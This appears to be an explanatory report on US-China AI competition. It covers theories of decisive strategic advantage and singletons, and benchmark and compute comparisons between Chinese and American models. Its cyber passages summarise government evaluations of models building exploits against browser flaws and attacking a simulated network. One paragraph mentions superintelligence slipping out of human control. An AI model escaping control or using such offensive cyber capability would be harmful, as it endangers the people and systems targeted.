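# Will AI competition between the United States, China and Russia produce a single dominant power?

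## What would it mean for one power to dominate, and who expects it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks which normally require human intelligence, such as writing software, translating a document or spotting a tank in a satellite photograph. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. Russian companies lag well behind, though Russia has a very large nuclear arsenal. All three governments treat AI as a source of wealth and military strength. Some analysts expect the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI to gain a permanent advantage over its rivals. Others expect two strong powers and no winner, and a few doubt that the contest is a race at all.

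Officials and executives often talk about winning the AI race but seldom say what the winner would get. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that governments and companies are competing for supremacy without a clear picture of what "winning" looks like or what geopolitical return their money will bring. People use "winning" to mean three outcomes of very different scale.

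### A lead, primacy and decisive strategic advantage

The smallest form of dominance is a lead, in which one country's AI is some months or years ahead and the others can still catch up. Suppose an American company releases a model that finds software flaws better than any other. For half a year only its customers and the American armed forces have anything like it, and then a Chinese company releases one about as good. The atomic bomb gave the United States a longer lead of the same kind. Bill Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points out that many of the bomb's developers expected an enduring advantage in 1945, but that American nuclear dominance lasted four years.

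A state has primacy when it is clearly the strongest and often gets its way, but cannot dictate to nuclear-armed rivals and holds back where a nuclear war might begin. The United States held that position after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In 1999 it led NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Russia's objections, and Russia could do little about it. When Russian troops entered Georgia in 2008, the United States did not fight them, although Georgia's government wanted to join NATO.

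The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". For example, a government with this advantage could order another to close its AI laboratories and hand over its missiles, and the second government would obey because it knew its missiles would never reach their targets. If the first government had only primacy, the second would refuse.

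Having the best weapon may not be enough to dominate. Members of Grace's reading group argued over whether the United States met Bostrom's standard in the first year of the atomic age. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replenishing its small stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle that counterfactual, but a monopoly on a devastating weapon falls short of the standard if the country attacked can keep fighting.

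Bostrom was writing about an AI project, which might be a company or a small team, and he distinguished having the advantage from using it. A project that used it could set up a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In the historical cases he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He thought a gap of that size could become decisive if AI improved fast enough, because a project that started just behind might still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence. Grace cautioned that AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a decisive advantage, since different parties might control different copies of it.

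The idea reached the American government after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three beliefs became popular together in policy circles: human-level AI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would seize lasting dominance. Under President Biden, policy came to centre on using chips as a chokepoint to slow China. The expected leader was now a country rather than Bostrom's "project". A state starts closer to dominance than a small team because it already commands an economy and an army, but it also faces other states that can watch it and retaliate. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes an economic counterpart, in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

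### Compute, frontier models and military power

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. A model is a very large collection of numbers. To train one, engineers run enormous quantities of text, images and code through thousands of chips, which adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's outputs. Answering each user's request then takes more chip time, so a country short of compute struggles both to build strong models and to serve them to millions of people. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for the best AI. Anthropic also defends American export controls on chips, which hold back its Chinese competitors, but few people in the field dispute the basic point. Compute also appeals to governments because chips are physical goods from a handful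 of factories, so their export is easier to block than the spread of ideas.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the main Chinese companies trying to catch up include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The frontier keeps moving, and Alvin Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that small Alibaba models that run on an iPhone now perform about as well as frontier models did a year earlier. Most of the argument about dominance concerns systems stronger than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field.

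Armed forces care about AI because much of war consists of finding things, deciding quickly and coordinating. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from the Washington consultancy American Global Strategies, lists the ordinary uses: fusing data from sensors and satellites into one picture, speeding up commanders' decisions, guiding precision weapons and air defences, planning logistics and steering autonomous vehicles. These would make an army better at what it already does, but the argument for total dominance depends on much stronger capabilities. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects these from the writings of people who take them seriously. They include new weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, vast coordinated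 drone swarms and automated factories that multiply output. No country has shown any of these at the strength the argument requires.

### Who expects what

Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever first develops very advanced AI wins outright. Its premise is that AI systems will eventually do most AI research. Progress would then depend on the quality of the best AI rather than the number of human experts, so the leading country would pull further ahead every month. That country could also use these systems for weapons research and become able to disarm its opponents cheaply. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". He expected the resulting military advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".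 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors compared a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is imperfect because the Spanish were also helped by smallpox and many thousands of local allies.

Some who share much of this reasoning want something milder than world domination. Once American victory was clear, Aschenbrenner would have the United States promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share AI's peaceful benefits, in exchange for limits on the spread of the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. In the terms above, that is primacy held by a coalition. All of them assume that the builders of superintelligence could keep it under control. People who reject that assumption expect the race to end with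 no human winner. Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years in the Chinese market and a fellow at the Asia Society, adds that the loudest advocates of the dominance view are AI companies and their investors, who want light regulation and public money. They do have that incentive, but it does not show that the view is false.

Another view is that leads will be short and both the United States and China will stay strong. Colin Kahl (2026), a former senior Pentagon official, predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" in his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race*. He divides the competition into several domains: the best models, chips and data centres, influence over the technologies and standards other countries use, and AI inside robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. An edge in one does not automatically carry over to the others. American firms could keep selling the most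 advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread cheaper, slightly weaker technology around the world and build it into machines. Kahl thinks this outcome became even more likely in December 2025, when President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, reaches a similar view for different reasons. He grants that American models are better, but he sees Chinese laboratories as persistent and well placed to follow if an American company reached superintelligence. Unless the advantage were immediately decisive, he doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb". Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy piece, reasonably replies that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in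 the Second World War, while coming second mattered much less in the Cold War. So the value of a short lead depends on whether the two countries are already fighting for survival.

In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made an older and more general argument that leads will be short. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, and that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. His argument is weaker for a superpower. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it could match all other countries combined by tripling its output while theirs stayed the same. That would still be a huge jump,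 though far smaller than 10,000-fold.

Others think China could come out ahead through industry and adoption. According to JPMorganChase's research centre, Americans are betting that the best models will bring an unassailable advantage, while the Chinese are betting that wide adoption and AI in physical systems will count for more. Graylin thinks the Chinese bet has more long-term value. He cites China's 54 per cent share of the world's industrial robot installations and its lead in 66 of the 74 critical technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks. The institute bases its rankings on highly cited research papers, so they measure research more than manufacturing. Wang also thinks China might do better once compute stops being the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power stations and revives its manufacturing. Neither man predicts Chinese world domination.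 Graylin concludes that there is no finish line and there are "many medals to win", so this position supports a Chinese lead, or at most Chinese primacy.

Others expect nuclear weapons or rivals' countermeasures to prevent any winner, however good the technology gets. Graylin is among them. He argues that to benefit from reaching superintelligence first, the United States would have to use it untested in an all-out first strike before its lead disappeared. Even if the strike took down China's infrastructure, he writes, the response would be "swift and devastating for both sides". Although Hendrycks and his co-authors invoke the conquistadors, they expect rivals to sabotage a project that came close to success. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, collects experts' views on whether AGI would alter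 the nuclear balance at all or would mainly put destructive power in more hands.

### What the leaders have said

American leaders use the most openly competitive language. Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in July his administration published an AI action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *The Real AI Race*, by Kahl and Jim Mitre in Foreign Affairs, quotes the order and Vice President JD Vance's wish that American AI remain "the gold standard worldwide". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Vance and Sacks were talking largely about markets and standards, a more limited goal than disarming China. Kahl and Mitre object that the slogan of winning the race mixes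 up at least five contests, including integrating AI into the economy and into national security organisations. Their companion essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, argues that reaching the frontier first does not win the other contests.

China's government set its best-known target in July 2017, when the State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The target concerns technological leadership and does not mention ruling other countries. Whether Chinese leaders are also pursuing AGI is harder to establish. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found "a messy and still-developing mix" of approaches. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. Trump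 and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

In the most famous statement on the subject, Vladimir Putin told students on 1 September 2017 that the one who becomes the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world", as AP's *Putin* (2017) reported. Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) took a nearly identical version from the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT. The Kremlin's official English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), contains only his opening remarks, which do not include this statement, so the English quotation rests on the news reports. Writers who repeat it usually omit that Putin then called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised to share Russian know-how with other nations.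 Because Russia is the weakest AI power of the three, his remarks sound more like a warning about other countries than a plan for his own. AAP's *Putin* (2017) reported that he also predicted at the same meeting that drones would fight future wars and that the side that lost its drones would have to surrender.

### The steps to a single dominant power

For AI competition to end with one state in Bostrom's position, several things have to happen, and each of them has its doubters.

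1. A lead must exist. American companies are ahead in the best models, and Chinese ones are ahead in putting AI into factories, so the answer already depends on which domain decides the outcome.
2. The lead must last long enough to use. If a country needs five years to turn better AI into better weapons, a six-month lead does nothing for it. Drexel thinks that Chinese laboratories follow too closely for either side to break away.
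3. The lead must grow, through AI that speeds up AI research or through profits that pay for more chips. A constant gap of six months would be decisive only if AI improved so fast that half a year separated ordinary systems from overwhelming ones, which is what Aschenbrenner imagines.
4. The lead must become usable power. The CNAS analysts argue that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The system would have to do valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not.
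5. The resulting power must overcome nuclear deterrence. China and Russia can both threaten retaliation, so the leader would have to destroy or block almost every warhead and be confident of that beforehand.
6. The advantage must survive whatever rivals do in the meantime. They can copy the technology, steal it, sabotage the leader's data centres, build more missiles or attack while they still can.

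A state that got as far as usable power would have primacy. Decisive strategic advantage also requires beating the nuclear deterrent and surviving rivals' responses. If each of the six steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all six would be about 12 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 53 per cent. These inputs are only illustrations, and a single number for each step doesn't show how the steps are connected. A sudden intelligence explosion, for example, would make a lead more likely to last, to grow and to produce new weapons. It would also give rivals their strongest reason to strike first, if they could see it coming.

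## How far behind American AI models are China's?

By most careful measurements, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. American companies have built every model that has topped the broadest index of AI ability since 2023. Estimates from the summer and autumn of 2026 ranged from about six weeks to about seven months, depending on who measured the gap, and one analyst put it at three per cent.

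The size of the American lead matters for policy. Amodei argued in September 2026 that American companies could slow AI development only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks benchmarks have consistently shown China behind, but that many Americans fear it is catching up regardless.

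### A gap in points and a gap in months

Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as programming problems or science questions. Few models take every benchmark, so their simple averages aren't fairly comparable. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a statistical method from exam design that estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model, which puts models that took different benchmarks on one scale. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

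The gap in points is the difference between the best American and the best Chinese score on a given day. The gap in months is the time since the best American score first reached the current best Chinese score. In the table that Epoch AI published in spring 2026, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5.4 Pro, the best American model that day, scores 157.7, a gap of six points. The American frontier had passed Kimi's level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so the gap in time was five months. Three days after Kimi came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. This widened the gap in points to almost eight, but the gap in time had grown by only three days.

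Averages over longer periods can also disagree. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points. The leading open-weight models in those months were Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by about 15 points a year, and at that rate eight points is a little over six months of progress. Yet Epoch puts the average lag for the same period at four months.

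Most of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch therefore recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. A model can pass that test even if its best estimate is lower than the leader's. When Epoch required a higher best estimate, the average lag rose to six months, which agrees with the division.

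Frontier scores also rise in steps, so converting points to months gives only a rough estimate. Epoch compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. For judging national power, six months is a better summary of the gap in early 2026 than four, because showing that a model is not clearly worse than an older rival does not show that it has matched it.

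Epoch gives two reasons why even the stricter figure may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them towards the public ones. The leading closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot test and score them.

### The record since 2023

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese score and measured how long ago the best American score had been no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest, from March 2023 to May 2024, was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

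GPT-4's lead was also unusually long for an American model. It led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now overtake one another every few months, but no Chinese company has led the index.

Chinese models trail American ones by fewer months than in 2023, but by about as many points. In early November 2023 GPT-4 led the best Chinese model, Yi-34B, by 8.6 points. GPT-5.2 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 7.7 points at the end of 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 in May 2026. Much of the reduction in months reflects faster progress everywhere. The best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so gaining eight points now takes about six months instead of about a year.

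The gap had narrowed by July 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.8, within two points of Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI. Two weeks later, GPT-5 widened the gap to four points. When Epoch's comparison of the two countries ended that December, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in late January 2026, nine months after o3 came out.

American companies spend far more and have far more chips than Chinese ones, so it is puzzling that the gap has stayed steady. *GLM-5.3*, an article in Interconnects, a newsletter that follows Chinese models closely, calls it "off-putting" that the Americans "can't seem to pull away". The article expresses doubt that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the major factor.

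### The American government's tests

The US government also measures the gap, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's newest model. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, and so was about eight months behind. The evaluation used nine benchmarks across five domains. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

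| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
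| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI turned these results into one score per model, using a simpler method related to Epoch's. The method assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

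DeepSeek's own report rates V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The table suggests why the two assessments differ so much. On the mathematics contests and science questions, V4 is close to the American models or ahead of Opus 4.6. It is well behind on the cyber challenges, on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Neither PortBench nor the ARC-AGI-2 set is public.

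The size of the gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI counted each domain equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test given to DeepSeek V4, carried as much weight as all three mathematics contests combined. That choice is defensible because nearly perfect contest scores do little to distinguish the models, but a comparison focused on mathematics would still show a much smaller gap.

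The result is open to two objections. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, because CAISI has not published it. CAISI also has a stake in the result, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip export controls, and a long Chinese lag makes those controls look effective. But keeping a test secret stops developers from training on it, and open models usually do worse on private tests. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The weakest part of the evaluation is probably the cyber figure, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks.

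CAISI soon lowered its estimate of the lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than DeepSeek V4, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8 and 80 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

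### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It cited Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5, then five weeks old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then one week old, at front-end coding. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, at 40 per cent lower cost.

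Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks, and its Kimi K3 outscored Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) noted that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and that none covered cyber operations, chemistry, biology or serious mathematics. The analyst accepted that Kimi K3's coding was comparable to the American frontier, but not that the model was better overall.

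The same analyst got very different gaps on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind. On the ECI, scaling01 estimated its score at 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2, which put it between two American models from February and March, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

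Five months is a large gap if progress is fast. According to scaling01, the length of programming tasks that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles roughly every four months. If the best American models can handle ten-hour tasks, a model five months behind can handle tasks of about four hours.

Forward projections give a longer lag. The analyst Scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview, a powerful model Anthropic announced in April 2026, scores 161 on the ECI, and projected that a Chinese model will match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone give a lag of about nine months. These projections depend heavily on the index used. If the same analyst's trends on the Artificial Analysis index are extended, China overtakes the United States in late 2027. Public release dates also leave out the time a company's staff have a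 model before its release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, is the most direct check. It used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 32 and 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

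The highest level on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached that level on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models had finished it six and seven times. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real target would be harder for all the models.

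These results show that Kimi K3 had not caught up across the board, but they are weaker evidence of how many months behind it was. Kimi K3 trailed by 44 percentage points on ExploitBench, but the frontier had advanced sharply within weeks. In CAISI's July tables, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Opus 4.8 scored 38, and both were less than three months older than Kimi K3. The two rounds of testing are not exactly comparable (GLM-5.2 scored 21 in one and 24 in the other), but on this benchmark Kimi K3 was at least three months behind and possibly not much more.

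The institutes called their assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which normally block dangerous requests. This makes the American models look more capable than the versions ordinary customers can buy, but it is the right comparison for a contest between governments, because a state would want the full capability.

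Open-weight models may also do better than such tests show. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, says that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" them, because the institute made no special effort to draw out their best performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and an army or intelligence service with a copy of the model could tune it much more thoroughly. Better prompting would probably add some points to Kimi K3's score, but it seems unlikely to raise the number of full exploits from none to 20 out of 41.

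AISI's wider measurements agree fairly well with CAISI's. GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on 70 short cyber tasks, and one almost seven months older in the simulated networks, where a model has to follow a plan over many steps. The lag in cyber operations had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI warned that this did not show whether Chinese developers could repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Chinese models were also far cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

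### Why other measures show almost no gap

Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at only 2.7 per cent, using a ranking based on human preferences. In such rankings, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Thousands of these votes determine each model's rating, much as game results determine a chess player's.

A percentage gap between ratings based on users' votes means very little. If the top rating is around 1,500, then 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and on the usual chess-style scale a 40-point lead means that users prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing how often users are predicted to prefer each model. The votes do show a modest preference for the leader, but most people ask for things that both models do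 well, such as a letter or a simple web page, and rarely for a working attack on Chrome.

A similar problem affects a figure from Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, which The Business Times reported on 5 October in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Lea wrote that the top Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 per cent, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. DeepSeek's model therefore lost 18.9 points, about 14 per cent more than the 16.6 Anthropic's lost, so the gap looks wider by that measure. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

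As models improve, scores on any fixed test bunch together near the top, and the gap appears to close even if the leader is pulling away on harder work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, calling every benchmark "a product of a particular era". The paper still describes Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, as capable of many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. The small gaps may therefore be the relevant ones for a company choosing a model to write routine software. Judging whether one country could do something the other cannot requires the hardest tests available, and those show larger gaps.

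Later evaluations in 2026 repeat the pattern. In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 60 to Claude Opus 5's 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model on the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests between the two comparisons, so nobody can tell from these scores how much of the widening came from better American models.

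The November scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the average lag since 2023. The article projects that the lag could reach nine months, because Washington has tightened its rules on the Asian data centres that rent Nvidia chips to Chinese developers, and American companies are making their models harder to distil.

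## Who has the chips, the electricity and the money?

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. American companies also raise and spend far more money. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it doesn't have enough chips to take advantage of it.

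The United States has seven times as much compute as China, but its models lead by only four to eight months. China's largest data centres are further behind, by nearly two years. Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips, first shipped in 2022, that would have the same processing power on paper. The largest Chinese sites that Epoch AI tracks have 120,000 to 130,000 each, a size that an American site had passed by February 2025. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months, and Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee now has about 1.1 million. Chinese models lag by less than the data centres do, partly because developers also use smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres, and partly because they use their chips efficiently.

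### How far efficiency can replace chips

AI developers need compute to run experiments, train models and serve users. In experiments, researchers try ideas on small models and check whether the gains hold at larger scale before a final training run. Most of the compute that laboratories pay for goes into experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a laboratory with few chips tests fewer ideas and builds smaller models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (maker of the GLM models) combined.

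Efficient methods can make up for some of a shortage in computing power. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks, is ten times higher. But efficient methods change the competition only if the richer side cannot use them too. If a new algorithm halves the computation everyone needs for training, a country with ten times as much computing power as its rival keeps the same advantage.

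Chinese laboratories could try to invent better methods first. Scarcity gives them a reason to take risks on unusual ideas, and DeepSeek has come up with several good ones. However, testing an idea at scale takes compute, and some inventions, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more as models get larger. Chinese laboratories could also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But copying still requires a new training run, which might take three months, and the leaders can copy Chinese methods in return, most easily from models with public weights. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs.

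Distillation probably helps more. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that it narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. Epoch thinks compute-poor laboratories probably cannot overcome a tenfold disadvantage, though another breakthrough like reasoning models could change that. Epoch also suggests that the gap in models has stayed steady because the gap in compute hasn't changed much either. This explanation fits the record since 2023, but it is only a plausible guess because Epoch has little data on companies' total compute budgets.

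### The two countries compared

The table lists the main inputs. The chip output estimates are from Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The investment figures are from Stanford University's AI Index, as reproduced on the website *US vs China*. The counts of notable models are from Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the index, and the electricity and staff comparisons are from Qian.

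| | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Largest data centre, in H100-equivalents | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 130,000 (Alibaba Zhangbei) | Epoch AI |
| AI chip output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | *US vs China* |
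| Electricity generation (United States = 1) | 1 | about 2 | Qian |
| Staff of a leading laboratory, end of 2025 (DeepSeek = 1) | 20 (Anthropic) | 1 (DeepSeek) | Qian |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |

The figures for Chinese compute may be too low. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), working from Epoch's data on computing clusters, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China reveals little about its infrastructure. Any undercount is unlikely to change the ranking. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about two million. Nvidia will ship more than ten times that total in 2026.

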